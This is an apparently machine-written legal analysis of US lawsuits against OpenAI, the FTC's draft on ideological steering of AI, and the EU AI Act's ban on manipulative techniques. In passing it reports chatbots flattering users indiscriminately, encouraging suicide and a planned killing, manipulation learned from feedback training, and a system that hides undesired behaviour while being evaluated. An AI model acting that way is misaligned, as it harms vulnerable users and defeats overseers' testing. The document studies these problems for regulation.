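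OpenAI answers that it has built protections for young users that many other AI products lack. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that the company requires users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they are under 18. OpenAI also says that it reminds people to take breaks after long use, that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of the teenagers who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. An average reveals little about the rare user who talks to ChatGPT all night, and these users matter most to the claims about delusions. OpenAI also launched a version for teenagers in August 2026. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the allegations may all concern events before that launch, though the states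 doubt that the current version is any safer.

The cases are at an early stage and the allegations are unproven. The eight states want civil penalties, the deletion of data and court orders that could halt tests of advanced AI until OpenAI adopts particular safeguards. Zweifel-Keegan thinks they filed separately so that local juries would hear the cases. OpenAI is fighting to keep Florida's lawsuit away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has also sued the company and Altman. California followed in November with a suit over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

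### Whether a court can recognise a delusion

The claim that ChatGPT reinforced a delusion assumes that the user's belief was a delusion. Often this causes no difficulty, because the belief can be checked. If a man believes that his neighbour has poisoned his water, a laboratory can test the water. But if he believes that God has chosen him for a mission, a court has no way to test the belief, and courts in the United States may not decide whether a religious belief is true.

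Psychiatrists have a partial answer. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual describes delusions as fixed beliefs that don't change in the face of conflicting evidence, and its glossary excludes beliefs that the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accepts, such as articles of religious faith. A court could rely on expert testimony under this definition without ruling on any established creed. But the exclusion applies only to beliefs that other people share. It would cover the Ballards' followers, but perhaps not Guy Ballard when he first came down from Mount Shasta and nobody else yet shared his belief. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time may produce many beliefs that nobody else holds, and some of those could be the start of a sincere private religion.

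The states may be able to win without settling this. For the deception claims, they have to show that OpenAI's own statement that the product is safe was misleading. If OpenAI knew that long conversations were leading some users to stop their medication or threaten their families, and kept advertising safety, a jury could find deception from the injuries and the company's records. The jury would have to decide whether the chatbot contributed to the injuries, but not whether any user really had a divine mission. Arizona's claim of a hidden design is similar. Someone who knew that a chatbot would praise almost any plan would give its praise less weight, whether the plan was good or bad.

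Evidence that a chatbot agrees with users indiscriminately would support that claim without a ruling on anyone's faith. Suppose one user tells the chatbot that an angel has ordered him to sell his house, and another says that an angel has forbidden him to sell his. If the chatbot praises both for their insight, it is probably agreeing because they want agreement. Florida's wording goes too far, since a duty to challenge users' beliefs would require software to argue with people about their religion. It is ordinary courtesy for a chatbot not to contradict a man who says that angels guide him, but if it tells him that the number plates outside his house are the sign he has been waiting for, it gives him new support for the belief.

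Judgements about belief could most easily return through court orders. If a judge told OpenAI to stop reinforcing delusions, the company's staff would have to list what counts as a delusion, and they would probably judge unfamiliar faiths more delusional than familiar ones. The FTC's 2026 proposal on AI accuracy raises a related problem for political answers. A court order could instead specify how the chatbot must respond when a user mentions going days without sleep, stopping prescribed medication or planning to hurt someone. Those signs are the same whether the user is talking about angels, the secret police or a lottery system.

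### The company's claims, one at a time

In the invented case, the claim about blood pressure is the easiest to test. The company needs proper scientific evidence that the practice it teaches lowers blood pressure, and the founder's faith in it is irrelevant, as the Feijos' was. The company might have such evidence if, for example, the practice is a breathing exercise that researchers have studied. In the political version, the same standard would apply to the movement's claim about its daily routine.

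Intent may matter more for the shelter claim than it does under the FTC's test. In *Illinois ex rel. Madigan v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), fundraisers had told donors that a large share of each gift would go to Vietnam veterans, while keeping 85 percent for themselves. The US Supreme Court allowed the state to sue them for fraud, but stressed that Illinois had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that they knew their statements were false, and that this requirement protected honest fundraisers' freedom of speech. It is less certain that a state could penalise a careless but honest mistake in a charitable appeal.

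A court can't test the claim that the chatbot transmits the words of a higher being, so deception law gives the man no remedy for it. He might have a stronger case over what the company didn't tell him. If it tuned the chatbot to increase gifts and let him think that its warmth had no commercial purpose, it hid something that would probably have mattered to a reasonable customer. The omission would be just as misleading if the chatbot spoke for a political movement. He would have to sue under state law, because only the FTC can enforce the federal statute.

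The advice to avoid his sister could count as unfair, since it may have helped cost him $40,000 and had no clear benefit to him. The company would reply that he could have avoided the loss by closing the app or calling her. European law suits his situation better because it bars traders from knowingly exploiting misfortunes such as bereavement, and the company knew about his from the first conversation. But the directive protects decisions about products, so if the service was free and the $40,000 was a donation, he would first have to persuade a court that he had been paying for the nightly talks.

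## The US proposal to treat ideological steering of AI as deception

Several states allege in lawsuits that OpenAI hid a design that made ChatGPT agree with its users. In July 2026 the FTC proposed using deception law against another kind of hidden design: training a model to favour an ideology without telling its users. The commission could prove many such cases by comparing a company's advertising with its training instructions, whatever the ideology. But some of the draft's wording would require officials to decide which answer to a contested question is accurate.

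### Two executive orders and a draft

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", in July 2025. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the order barred federal agencies from buying AI models that sacrifice accuracy to "ideological agendas". It listed ideas the administration objects to, including critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism.

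That order covered only government purchases, but Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, extended to the private market. Trump directed the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive practices displaces state laws that "require alterations of the truthful outputs of AI models", and singled out Colorado's AI law.

The FTC (2026) announced on July 1 that its members had voted 2–0 to approve a draft of its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and it invited comments until July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. A policy statement is normally the least binding kind of guidance an agency issues (BCLP, *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, 2026). Even a final version would create no new offence, but it would show companies which cases the commission might bring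 under existing law.

### How a hidden aim becomes deception

Techdirt's *The FTC Would Like To Decide Which AI Answers Are Too Woke* (2026) reprints passages in which the FTC argues that AI companies have for years advertised their systems, explicitly or by implication, as aiming for the best possible output. Consumers therefore expect truthful answers, the commission says, and have "no basis to believe" that a system serves an undisclosed ideological aim. A company that steers its model towards such an aim may be deceiving them.

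The commission quotes the companies' marketing as evidence. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) mentions Anthropic's description of its model Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The commission also cites Anthropic's research on people who ask Claude for guidance about relationships, personal development and spirituality, and a finding that users accept answers without checking them more than 90 percent of the time. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical help. Heavy reliance means that deception would do more harm, but it doesn't show what people think a company is trying to do, since someone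 who follows a chatbot's recipe without checking it has probably formed no view of the model's politics.

The commission's draft is aimed at companies that deliberately design models to give distorted answers. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* quotes the draft's main example, a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. The company's reason would not matter, even if it was trying to obey a state law. The commission does not treat hallucinations, the false answers that models sometimes give because of their technical limits, as deceptive. A company would break the law over hallucinations only if it misrepresented how often they happen.

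A company could avoid liability by telling users what its model prioritises. Disclosing this only in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would mentioning it once and then advertising the model as simply the most accurate. The further the model departs from what users would expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice would have to be.

### Two ways to read the draft

On a narrow reading of the proposal, the FTC would consider only whether a company told the truth about its own aims. Suppose a company advertises an assistant with "no political agenda" but gives the people who rate the model's answers written instructions to mark down criticism of one party. The FTC could prove deception by comparing the advertisement with the instructions, without deciding whether the party deserves criticism. It could bring the same case against a company that protected the opposing party.

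Intent usually doesn't matter in deception law, but it does under this reading, because a claim about what a company is aiming at is a claim about its state of mind. The FTC would need the kind of evidence that prosecutors looked for in *Ballard*, such as internal messages. Justice Jackson's worry about juries also applies to officials, who may conclude too quickly that somebody rigged a model's answers if they find those answers absurd.

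On the broad reading, officials would compare the model's answers with the accurate ones and treat the difference as the offence. Phrases such as "suppression of accuracy" and "distorted" support this reading. This would do little harm when historical records can settle the question, such as the date of a treaty. But scholars disagree about why one group earns less than another, so an official judging a model's answer to that question would have to side with some of them.

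The draft supports both readings. Its allowance for disclosure fits the narrow one, since a company that openly states its aim is not hiding it, however bad the model's answers are. In a more ambiguous footnote, the commission concedes that the exact line around bias "may be difficult to draw", but says that forcing a system to prioritise "a singular ideological objective over all else" crosses it.

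Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, consider that footnote the most unconstitutional part of the draft. They argue that the FTC can't police claims of accuracy without policing accuracy itself. In 1922 the Encyclopedia Americana promised accuracy and fairness without political or religious bias, but when the FTC acted against encyclopedia publishers, it challenged their sales practices. In 2004 the commission's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate a complaint about the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he saw no way to evaluate the complaint without evaluating the news.

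They are right about a bare promise to be accurate or fair, but a company can make more specific promises. If it says it doesn't train its model to favour any party, a court can check that claim against the company's training records. A case could also rest on the company's own view of the facts. If a manager's memo calls a statistic correct and orders staff to train the model to give a different one, the commission doesn't need to decide which figure is right.

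### Whether a neutral model exists

In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF argue that developers make value judgements throughout training, so there is no neutral, purely factual version of a language model for a company to distort or for the government to restore. A model first learns statistical patterns from a huge body of text. Developers then train it to answer questions and behave usefully, partly by collecting people's preferences between possible answers.

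The FTC could accept all of this and still defend the narrow reading, because a company that has to make choices can still lie about them. The groups approve of the commission's earlier AI cases, including one against a company that misstated the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text and one over a claim that a chatbot could replace a lawyer. But if the commission wants to punish departures from a neutral model, it has no good answer to the groups' objection.

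The groups also ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. An agency would announce that papers have promised to report the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer. Few people would call that consumer protection. The FTC might reply that newspaper readers expect an editorial line, while people who buy a problem-solving tool do not. That may be true of some users, but the groups point out that the draft cites no survey, consumer study or complaint data to support it. Companies also promise different things in the marketing the draft quotes, such as being "truth-seeking" or "safe".

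The commission's claim is about what people expect from AI systems in general, which goes well beyond the wording of any one advertisement. A survey of what users think developers optimise for would make its case much stronger.

### One-sided examples

The three groups find further evidence of bias in the commission's examples. Besides its example about "historical injustices", the draft warns against companies putting "so-called 'equity'" ahead of accuracy. Both phrases belong to one side of an American political argument. Techdirt mentions a former FTC lawyer who sarcastically asked the commission to publish a quarterly "schedule of values" so that companies would know which ideologies to support.

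The commission could answer that its principle also covers a company that secretly trains its model to play down past injustices. It could add that example to the final version and show that it is serious by bringing such a case. If it did neither, developers would have good reason to think one kind of steering is riskier than the other. The groups also warn that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety, which should worry people who like the present examples.

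### What a company would have to disclose

The notice the FTC is considering could require a company to say something it doesn't believe. Developers who adjust a model for fairness may think they are making it more accurate, but they would have to announce that they had put another aim ahead of accuracy. The American Civil Liberties Union's *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) adds that such an open-ended standard would give officials wide discretion over editorial decisions.

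The commission could meet much of this objection by asking companies for factual disclosures. Public Knowledge and its partners suggest that the government might lawfully require companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question. These prompts already exist, so companies wouldn't have to describe their own values in the government's terms. The groups cite a 2026 study in which 89 percent of participants supported some openness about system prompts. Executive Order 14319 already lets companies selling to the government comply by disclosing theirs.

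A system prompt reveals only part of the steering, though, because a company can train a preference into the model and leave the prompt blank. Users would learn more if companies published the guidelines for the people who rate answers, but this would also expose more of the editorial work that the ACLU wants to protect.

### The conflict with Colorado

According to the FTC, Colorado's original AI law imposed broad duties on companies to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact (worse results for a protected group), even when the effect came from a customer's foreseeable use of the output. In April 2026 xAI sued to stop the law, the federal Justice Department joined the case, and a court blocked enforcement. Colorado's legislature replaced the law in May. PPC Land reports that the new version takes effect January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and that the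 FTC thinks it raises many of the same concerns.

The commission reasons that a company might quietly alter accurate outputs to avoid liability in Colorado. If the company still advertises accuracy, it deceives its customers, and federal law overrides any state law that requires deception.

The ACLU replies that discrimination in hiring, housing or lending is conduct, so a ban on it doesn't force anyone to say something false. It also argues that unregulated systems are often inaccurate. For example, a LinkedIn algorithm recommended men over women because men hunted for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. The ACLU adds that people may reasonably expect an AI tool to obey anti-discrimination law. That is plausible, but it doesn't resolve the FTC's concern. An employer who asks for the best candidates may want to know that the software adjusted its ranking, even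 if the adjustment was lawful and improved the ranking.

EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues that a company doesn't deceive anyone by complying with state AI law, and that the FTC can't use a policy statement to override state laws when Congress has failed to do so. The FTC can partly answer these objections, because obeying a state law doesn't excuse violating federal law, as even Public Knowledge and its partners accept. The FTC can also give its view on whether state and federal law conflict, which courts can accept or reject.

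The larger problem for the FTC is that it allows companies to steer their models if they tell users. A company could therefore comply with both Colorado's law and federal law by steering its model and disclosing that it does so. The commission would need to find a state law that forbids the disclosure, and Public Knowledge and its partners say it has identified none that requires deception. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC might instead argue that state laws obstruct federal law by pressuring companies to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. That is a weaker claim, because a law can make disclosure difficult without requiring deception.

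Some people who dislike state regulation also oppose the proposal. In the R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer share the commission's worry about a patchwork of state rules and count more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states. They want Congress to create a national framework but oppose "algorithmic speech policing" by the FTC. The commission could reply that it must enforce the existing ban on deception until Congress acts, and that comparing advertisements with training records is ordinary enforcement. To make that reply convincing, it would have to remove the language about distorted answers.

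### A lawsuit over contested medicine

Medical claims raise a similar difficulty, because evidence can settle them in principle but often hasn't yet. In June 2026 the FTC sued a transgender health nonprofit, according to Techdirt, which strongly opposes the suit. A month earlier, a federal court found that the commission's investigation of the group violated the First Amendment. That ruling concerned the investigation, so it does not by itself decide the lawsuit.

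*FTC v. Agora Financial* (2021) suggests how a court could separate medical sales claims from medical opinion. The FTC challenged the publisher of a book that recommended ways to reduce the risks and symptoms of type 2 diabetes. According to Szóka and colleagues, the court would have examined the medical claims if the company had been selling a treatment. Because it was selling a book, the court left the book's untested theories to medical debate and found only two misrepresentations in the advertising that the FTC could pursue.

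Under that approach, the FTC could act against a clinic that advertises a success rate it never measured. It would find it much harder to act against an association that publishes its interpretation of disputed studies, and if it punished only one side's interpretation, it would be using its enforcement power to settle the dispute. Under the broad reading of the AI draft, officials would have to choose whether to do the same whenever a user asked a chatbot if a disputed treatment works.

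### The political chatbot

The draft would do little for the man in the political version of the hypothetical case, because the chatbot told him it spoke for a movement and so did not hide its ideological aim. If the company hid that it aimed to increase his gifts, he could already challenge that omission under state consumer law.

Suppose instead that the company had sold the chatbot as an impartial guide to the news and secretly trained it to lead users into the movement. On the narrow reading, the FTC could prove deception from the advertisement and the training instructions, without knowing where history is heading. It could bring the same case if the company had sold the chatbot as an impartial guide to life and secretly trained it to lead users to the higher being.

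The two readings give different results if the founder sincerely believes the doctrine. He might advertise the chatbot as "the most accurate guide to history" and train it on the doctrine because he thinks the doctrine is true. His advertisement matches his aim, so there is no deception under the narrow reading. The FTC could win only by showing that the doctrine is wrong, and in the religious version the Constitution would bar it from trying. If he had promised "no political agenda", however, the promise would be false no matter how firmly he believed the doctrine.

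The FTC's authority covers only commerce, so it might still not reach a $40,000 donation to a political movement, although a subscription to the chatbot would clearly be commercial. Szóka and colleagues note that the commission's 2024 rule against impersonation excluded misrepresentations in political speech because of this limit. They also argue that the FTC has no jurisdiction over speech without an economic motive, which would matter if the founder wanted converts more than money.

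## The EU ban on subliminal and manipulative AI techniques

Under the FTC's proposal, a company that openly states its ideology is not deceiving anyone, whatever methods its chatbot uses to persuade people. The EU's AI Act targets those methods. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. It contains no test of whether a user's beliefs are true, but officials may still have to judge what is true to decide what is deceptive, what an informed decision requires and what counts as harm.

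### From hidden images to chatbots

The European Commission proposed a much narrower ban in 2021. It covered only subliminal techniques, which influence a person below conscious awareness, and only systems meant to change behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, harm to groups, and financial and economic harm. The final text also covers systems that distort behaviour even if nobody intended it.

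The additions made the ban relevant to chatbots, whose users can read every word on the screen. They also made the ban harder to apply neutrally, because a statement is deceptive only if it is false or misleading, whereas an image that appears for a few milliseconds is hidden whatever it shows.

To use the ban, an authority must establish all of the following:

- A company places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
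- The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- That decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

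The ban applies even if the service is free, and it protects everyone, not only consumers. The man's donation would therefore cause less difficulty here than under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive.

The Act leaves most of these terms undefined. The fullest explanation is in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which appeared two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the law firm Paul, Weiss expects authorities and courts to find them persuasive.

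### Subliminal techniques

The European Commission gives familiar examples of subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice, speech masked by other sounds, and pictures hidden inside other pictures. It also describes a hypothetical game, controlled through a headset that detects brain activity, that secretly gets players to reveal bank details. Some of its other examples are less obviously subliminal, such as a system that draws attention to one thing so that users miss another, or one that alters users' sense of time and makes them impatient.

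Scholars disagree about how broadly to define "subliminal". *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) cites one proposal that limits the term to sensory stimuli people can't consciously perceive, including those lasting less than 50 milliseconds. Other scholars want a broader definition. Under the narrow one, an ordinary text conversation contains almost nothing subliminal.

The European Commission at one point suggests a much broader reading, in which a technique can be subliminal if people are unaware of the influence, of how it works, or of its effects on their decisions, values and opinions. Few people know how a good sermon or a campaign slogan works on them, so this reading could make much ordinary persuasion subliminal. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the reference to values and opinions highly subjective and expects it to be difficult to apply.

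The narrow definition is easier to apply neutrally, because an engineer can measure how long an image stays on the screen without considering what it shows. It also reduces protection only slightly, since the ban on manipulative techniques can cover slower methods that users notice.

### Manipulation that nobody planned

The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as ones that "are designed or objectively aim" to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy and free choice. They typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a difficult situation. Examples include background sound that makes users anxious enough to act harmfully and a system that uses personal data to write highly persuasive messages for one individual. People may be aware of the influence and still unable to resist it, so the ban can cover open pressure, which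 definitions of manipulation based on secrecy leave out.

The Commission thinks that the ban applies even when no human intended the manipulation, although the word "purposefully" seems to require somebody with a purpose. A model may learn manipulative techniques from the many examples in its training data. It may also learn them through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer and so can reward it for manipulating those people. But if the manipulation is "merely incidental", the Commission would not apply the ban to a company that took appropriate precautions against likely significant harm.

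A company facing a large fine would probably contest this interpretation. It could argue that a system without intentions can't do anything purposefully, and that the Commission itself wants the bans read narrowly. The Commission's best reply is that the Act also covers techniques that merely have the effect of distorting behaviour. That reply isn't conclusive, because a company can purposefully use a technique without intending its worst effects. For example, it might design guilt-inducing messages to sell subscriptions and find that some users borrow money to keep paying. The company could therefore argue that "purposefully" describes the use of the technique and "effect" covers unintended results, so both words still have a meaning.

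Krook thinks it is exceptionally hard to show that a chatbot purposefully manipulated someone, although he also thinks the Act treats foreseeable results as intended. He relied partly on a 2023 draft. If courts accept the Commission's later interpretation, an authority could rely on what the system did and what precautions the company took. It would not have to show that anyone meant to manipulate, or ask what the founder believed about the higher being.

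### Deception and checkable facts

The European Commission describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour. Its examples include a scam in which a chatbot imitates the voice of a friend or relative, and a system that learns to recognise when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behaviour, and resumes it afterwards. The Commission usually doesn't consider hallucinations deceptive if the company has warned users about them and built in safeguards, but it is stricter about systems for sensitive areas such as health, education and elections.

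An investigator can prove that a voice was synthetic, or that a system behaved differently during tests, without judging whether any doctrine is true. But the Commission's definition isn't limited to such facts. An official who thinks the higher being is imaginary could classify everything the chatbot says on its behalf as false information.

European human rights law strongly supports a narrower reading. The Commission accepts that the Act must be interpreted in light of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international human rights conventions. It also lists freedom of thought, conscience and religion among the rights the bans are meant to uphold. Officials could respect that freedom by limiting "deceptive" to matters they can check, such as who runs the chatbot, what the company trained it to achieve and where the money goes. In politics, the term would then cover a wrong election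 date but not a theory of history.

Labelling alone will not prevent deception. A separate part of the Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, but the Commission warns that deception can continue even when people are told this. Krook cites an experiment in which some users took a chatbot for a human even though the researchers had identified it as a machine. He also points to growing evidence that labels can make people trust a system more.

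### What an informed decision requires

For the ban to apply, the technique must have the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. The European Commission thinks this objective can belong to the company or to the system itself, which may have goals that nobody explicitly programmed. As an example of an unintended effect, it describes a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and leads some of them to exercise without rest or water. The ban would apply even though the company only wanted to make people healthier, if it could reasonably expect certain users to follow the advice and suffer serious injury, such as a heart attack, and did not take proper precautions.

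Material distortion means a substantial loss of the ability to make an informed decision. The Commission borrows much of its approach from EU consumer law, so an authority can act when distortion is likely, even if it hasn't happened yet. Authorities would normally consider the effect on the average member of the group that a system affects. But when manipulation is highly personal, as it could be with a chatbot that adapts to one man's grief over three months, they may examine its effect on that individual.

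The Commission considers that a person needs to understand the relevant information to make an informed decision, including the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect their behaviour. This standard is difficult to apply to faith. An official might conclude that the man needed to hear that most people doubt the higher being exists, or that prayer brought him no benefit. Either conclusion would be a judgement on his religion.

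Officials could avoid this by asking only for information that a believer and a sceptic would both want before giving money. Both would want to know how much the man had already given, who received it, whether he could get it back, and whether the company had tuned the chatbot to increase gifts. This list doesn't include every fact that might have changed his mind, but it lets officials assess his decision without judging whether his beliefs are true.

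Article 5(1)(a) requires a decision that leads to harm or is likely to, although the Commission also mentions distortion of how people form opinions and beliefs, which might suggest that a changed belief is enough. If months of flattery turn someone into a monarchist who never acts on that belief, the ban doesn't apply. The requirement means the ban doesn't cover most gradual shifts in political opinion, including the kind in the Ada Lovelace Institute's scenario, but it also keeps officials from deciding which opinions people should have formed.

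It is also difficult to decide what the person would otherwise have done. If officials compare a convert with someone who never used the chatbot, then by that test every successful missionary has also changed someone's decision. They should compare him with someone who heard the same doctrine without the manipulative technique. If the man would have given the same amount without the constant praise and the advice to avoid his sister, the doctrine persuaded him and the technique made no difference.

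### Proving the cause

An authority must also show a plausible link from the technique to the distorted decision, and from that decision to the harm. The European Commission excludes harm from outside factors the company could neither control nor reasonably foresee, such as depression caused by events in a user's private life unrelated to the system.

Krook illustrates the difficulty with the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking for six weeks to a chatbot called Eliza. Eliza had encouraged him to kill himself and meet it in heaven, and his widow blamed the conversations for his death. Krook thinks it would be hard to attribute the death to the chatbot alone, because the man was already in despair. He adds that someone could argue the conversations were too abstract, religious or hypothetical.

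Neither point should defeat a case under Article 5(1)(a). The Commission asks for a plausible causal link, not proof that the chatbot was the only cause. It also gives a chatbot that promotes self-harm as an example of a system that causes physical harm. The religious language shouldn't matter either, since encouraging someone to die to reach heaven is as dangerous as encouraging them to die for any other reason.

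Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow. Chail believed he was communicating with an angel through a chatbot. When he asked whether he would be able to do it, the chatbot told him he would. In 2023 an English judge called his belief in the angel delusional. An authority could apply the EU ban to similar facts without deciding whether the belief was delusional, because the encouragement would be just as dangerous if he had thought he was talking to a fellow revolutionary.

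### When a conversion or a gift counts as harm

The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, but it must be significant. The European Commission would consider how severe and lasting it is, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises would normally be too minor. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and risks leading them to suicide could meet the test, but one that only keeps them engaged by acting like a human would not.

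A conversion is harder to classify, because the convert and his family may disagree about whether it has harmed him. The Commission counts damage to mental health and to "psychological and emotional well-being" as harm. A doctor can diagnose insomnia or depression whatever the patient believes. But a man who has given up his old friends for prayer may feel better than he has in years, while his sister is sure that his life has got worse. An official who agreed with the sister just because the man now prays would be treating the religion itself as an injury. It would be safer to count only effects that are harmful whatever decision led to them, such as illness or serious debt.

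Officials assessing a gift could look only at whether the donor can still pay for ordinary needs, as with the fairness factor in California's elder-abuse law. Even under that test, a vow of poverty would qualify as financial harm. But the ban applies only when someone uses a forbidden technique, and a monastery that explains the vow openly and gives newcomers a year to think hasn't used one.

One of the Commission's examples departs from neutrality. In it, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission doesn't consider the chatbot likely to cause significant harm, because users' discomfort is temporary and the long-term health benefits outweigh it.

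Most people would approve of that goal, but the reasoning becomes a problem if the habit is going to church. Officials would have to decide whether people benefit from giving up worship before they could say whether the benefit outweighs the discomfort. They could reach the same result for smoking by finding only that the discomfort is too slight to be significant. This second approach would treat religion and politics alike, but it would also let a company use hidden techniques to draw people gently into a faith or a party, as long as nobody suffered much.

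Another risk is that officials will judge political beliefs when they apply the ban. The Commission accepts that harm to individuals can combine with wider harm to society. One of its examples of exploiting vulnerable people is a chatbot that pushes migrants towards extremist views, including violence against others. Officials can identify incitement to violence without judging an ideology, but "extremist" on its own often describes how far a view is from their own. The Commission limits this risk by always requiring material and significant effects on individuals. An authority therefore shouldn't be able to ban a chatbot only because it spreads ideas that officials think are bad for democracy.

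### Where persuasion ends

The Act doesn't ban lawful persuasion. The European Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims and respectful of a person's ability to weigh what they hear. It can appeal to emotion as well as reason. Manipulation is usually covert and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. The Commission says advertising isn't inherently manipulative. Subliminal techniques can also be lawful when people consent to them. A language app may use them if it tells users and they freely agree, and the Commission says doctors may use them in treatment under certain conditions, including the patient's explicit consent.

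The Commission expects persuasion to provide "relevant and accurate information" and to align the interests and benefits of both sides, but neither expectation suits religious or political speech. A sincere missionary can't show that a promise of eternal life is accurate, and a party's opponents will deny that its new members benefit. That alone doesn't make either speaker manipulative, since an authority must still prove every condition of the ban. But officials would do better to ask whether users knew who was trying to persuade them and had a real opportunity to refuse.

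The guidelines contain little about belief that would help officials with such cases. In the part on manipulation and exploitation, religion appears only in connection with vulnerable minorities and discrimination. The same part briefly covers political advertising, where the Commission thinks following the EU's separate rules on targeting voters will help advertisers stay within lawful persuasion. That part has no example of a missionary chatbot or a religious conversion, so an authority that received a complaint about one would have to work out the limits itself.

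### Accurate answers that mislead

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that regulators rely too heavily on accuracy when they try to make chatbots safer. A chatbot can mislead through emphasis or context without stating anything false. It can be sycophantic, or make a disputed view look like a consensus by presenting only one perspective. They add that greater accuracy can make the problem worse, because people who trust a system stop checking it. In a long conversation, a chatbot's influence may build up in steps too small for a human reviewer to notice.

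This criticism applies only partly to Article 5(1)(a). A manipulative technique doesn't need to involve a falsehood, and "deceptive" covers misleading as well as false information. The European Commission also draws on the consumer-law rule that accurate information can mislead. The doctor in Gorin's example, who mentions only the 10 percent of patients who die, could therefore be using a deceptive technique.

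The doctor's presentation is easy to assess because the survival rate is known. But an official who calls a chatbot's one-sided account of a religion misleading needs some idea of what a balanced account would include. Li and colleagues recognise a version of this problem, noting that truth in politics, history and ethics is contested and warning that accuracy rules may push developers towards dominant views. As with claims of sycophancy, an authority could instead check whether the chatbot changes its account to suit each user.

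A broader worry is that people who use the same few models will gradually come to think alike. The ban would not address this, because it requires significant harm and a person who adopts a common opinion has usually suffered none. A law that did address it would have to treat some distribution of opinions as the right one, which would intrude on belief much more than anything in the Act does.

### Whether the threshold is too high

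The Future of Privacy Forum also finds the overall threshold high. For example, it notes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm. Krook doubts that the Act will stop chatbots that worsen a person's mental state over months or years, because each conversation may seem insignificant.

On Krook's point, the European Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up over time, so an authority doesn't have to trace it to a single conversation. It will still be hard to prove that the AI caused the harm, since the people most at risk often have other problems that could explain their decline.

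The Commission has a better answer to the complaint about the threshold. Milder manipulation can still break EU consumer law, which doesn't require significant harm, and the Digital Services Act bans deceptive interface designs on online platforms. Data protection law also requires companies to handle personal information fairly. These laws still leave gaps, because a political movement that offers a free chatbot may not be selling anything or running a platform. But a ban that applies to religious and political speech and carries some of the Act's heaviest penalties should be hard to trigger. With a low threshold, officials could act against a preacher's chatbot because a few followers had become unhappy.

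### Fines and early enforcement

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. According to Paul, Weiss, these penalties began on August 2, 2025. National market surveillance authorities, which also police the safety of other products, enforce the ban.

Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities, so the man's sister could do so while he was still devoted to the higher being. But relatives may object to the religion more than to the technique, as the father of the Greek airman Kafkas perhaps did. An authority should therefore require evidence of how the chatbot behaved before acting on a family's distress.

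The European Commission has separate powers over companies that make general-purpose AI models. Since August 2026 it can evaluate their models, restrict their access to the market and fine them up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission counts "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks covered by the new rules, according to McNeil (2026) in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. It was also adding 38 people to its AI Office and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. Through that channel, employees who know how a company trained its chatbot could supply evidence that users never see.

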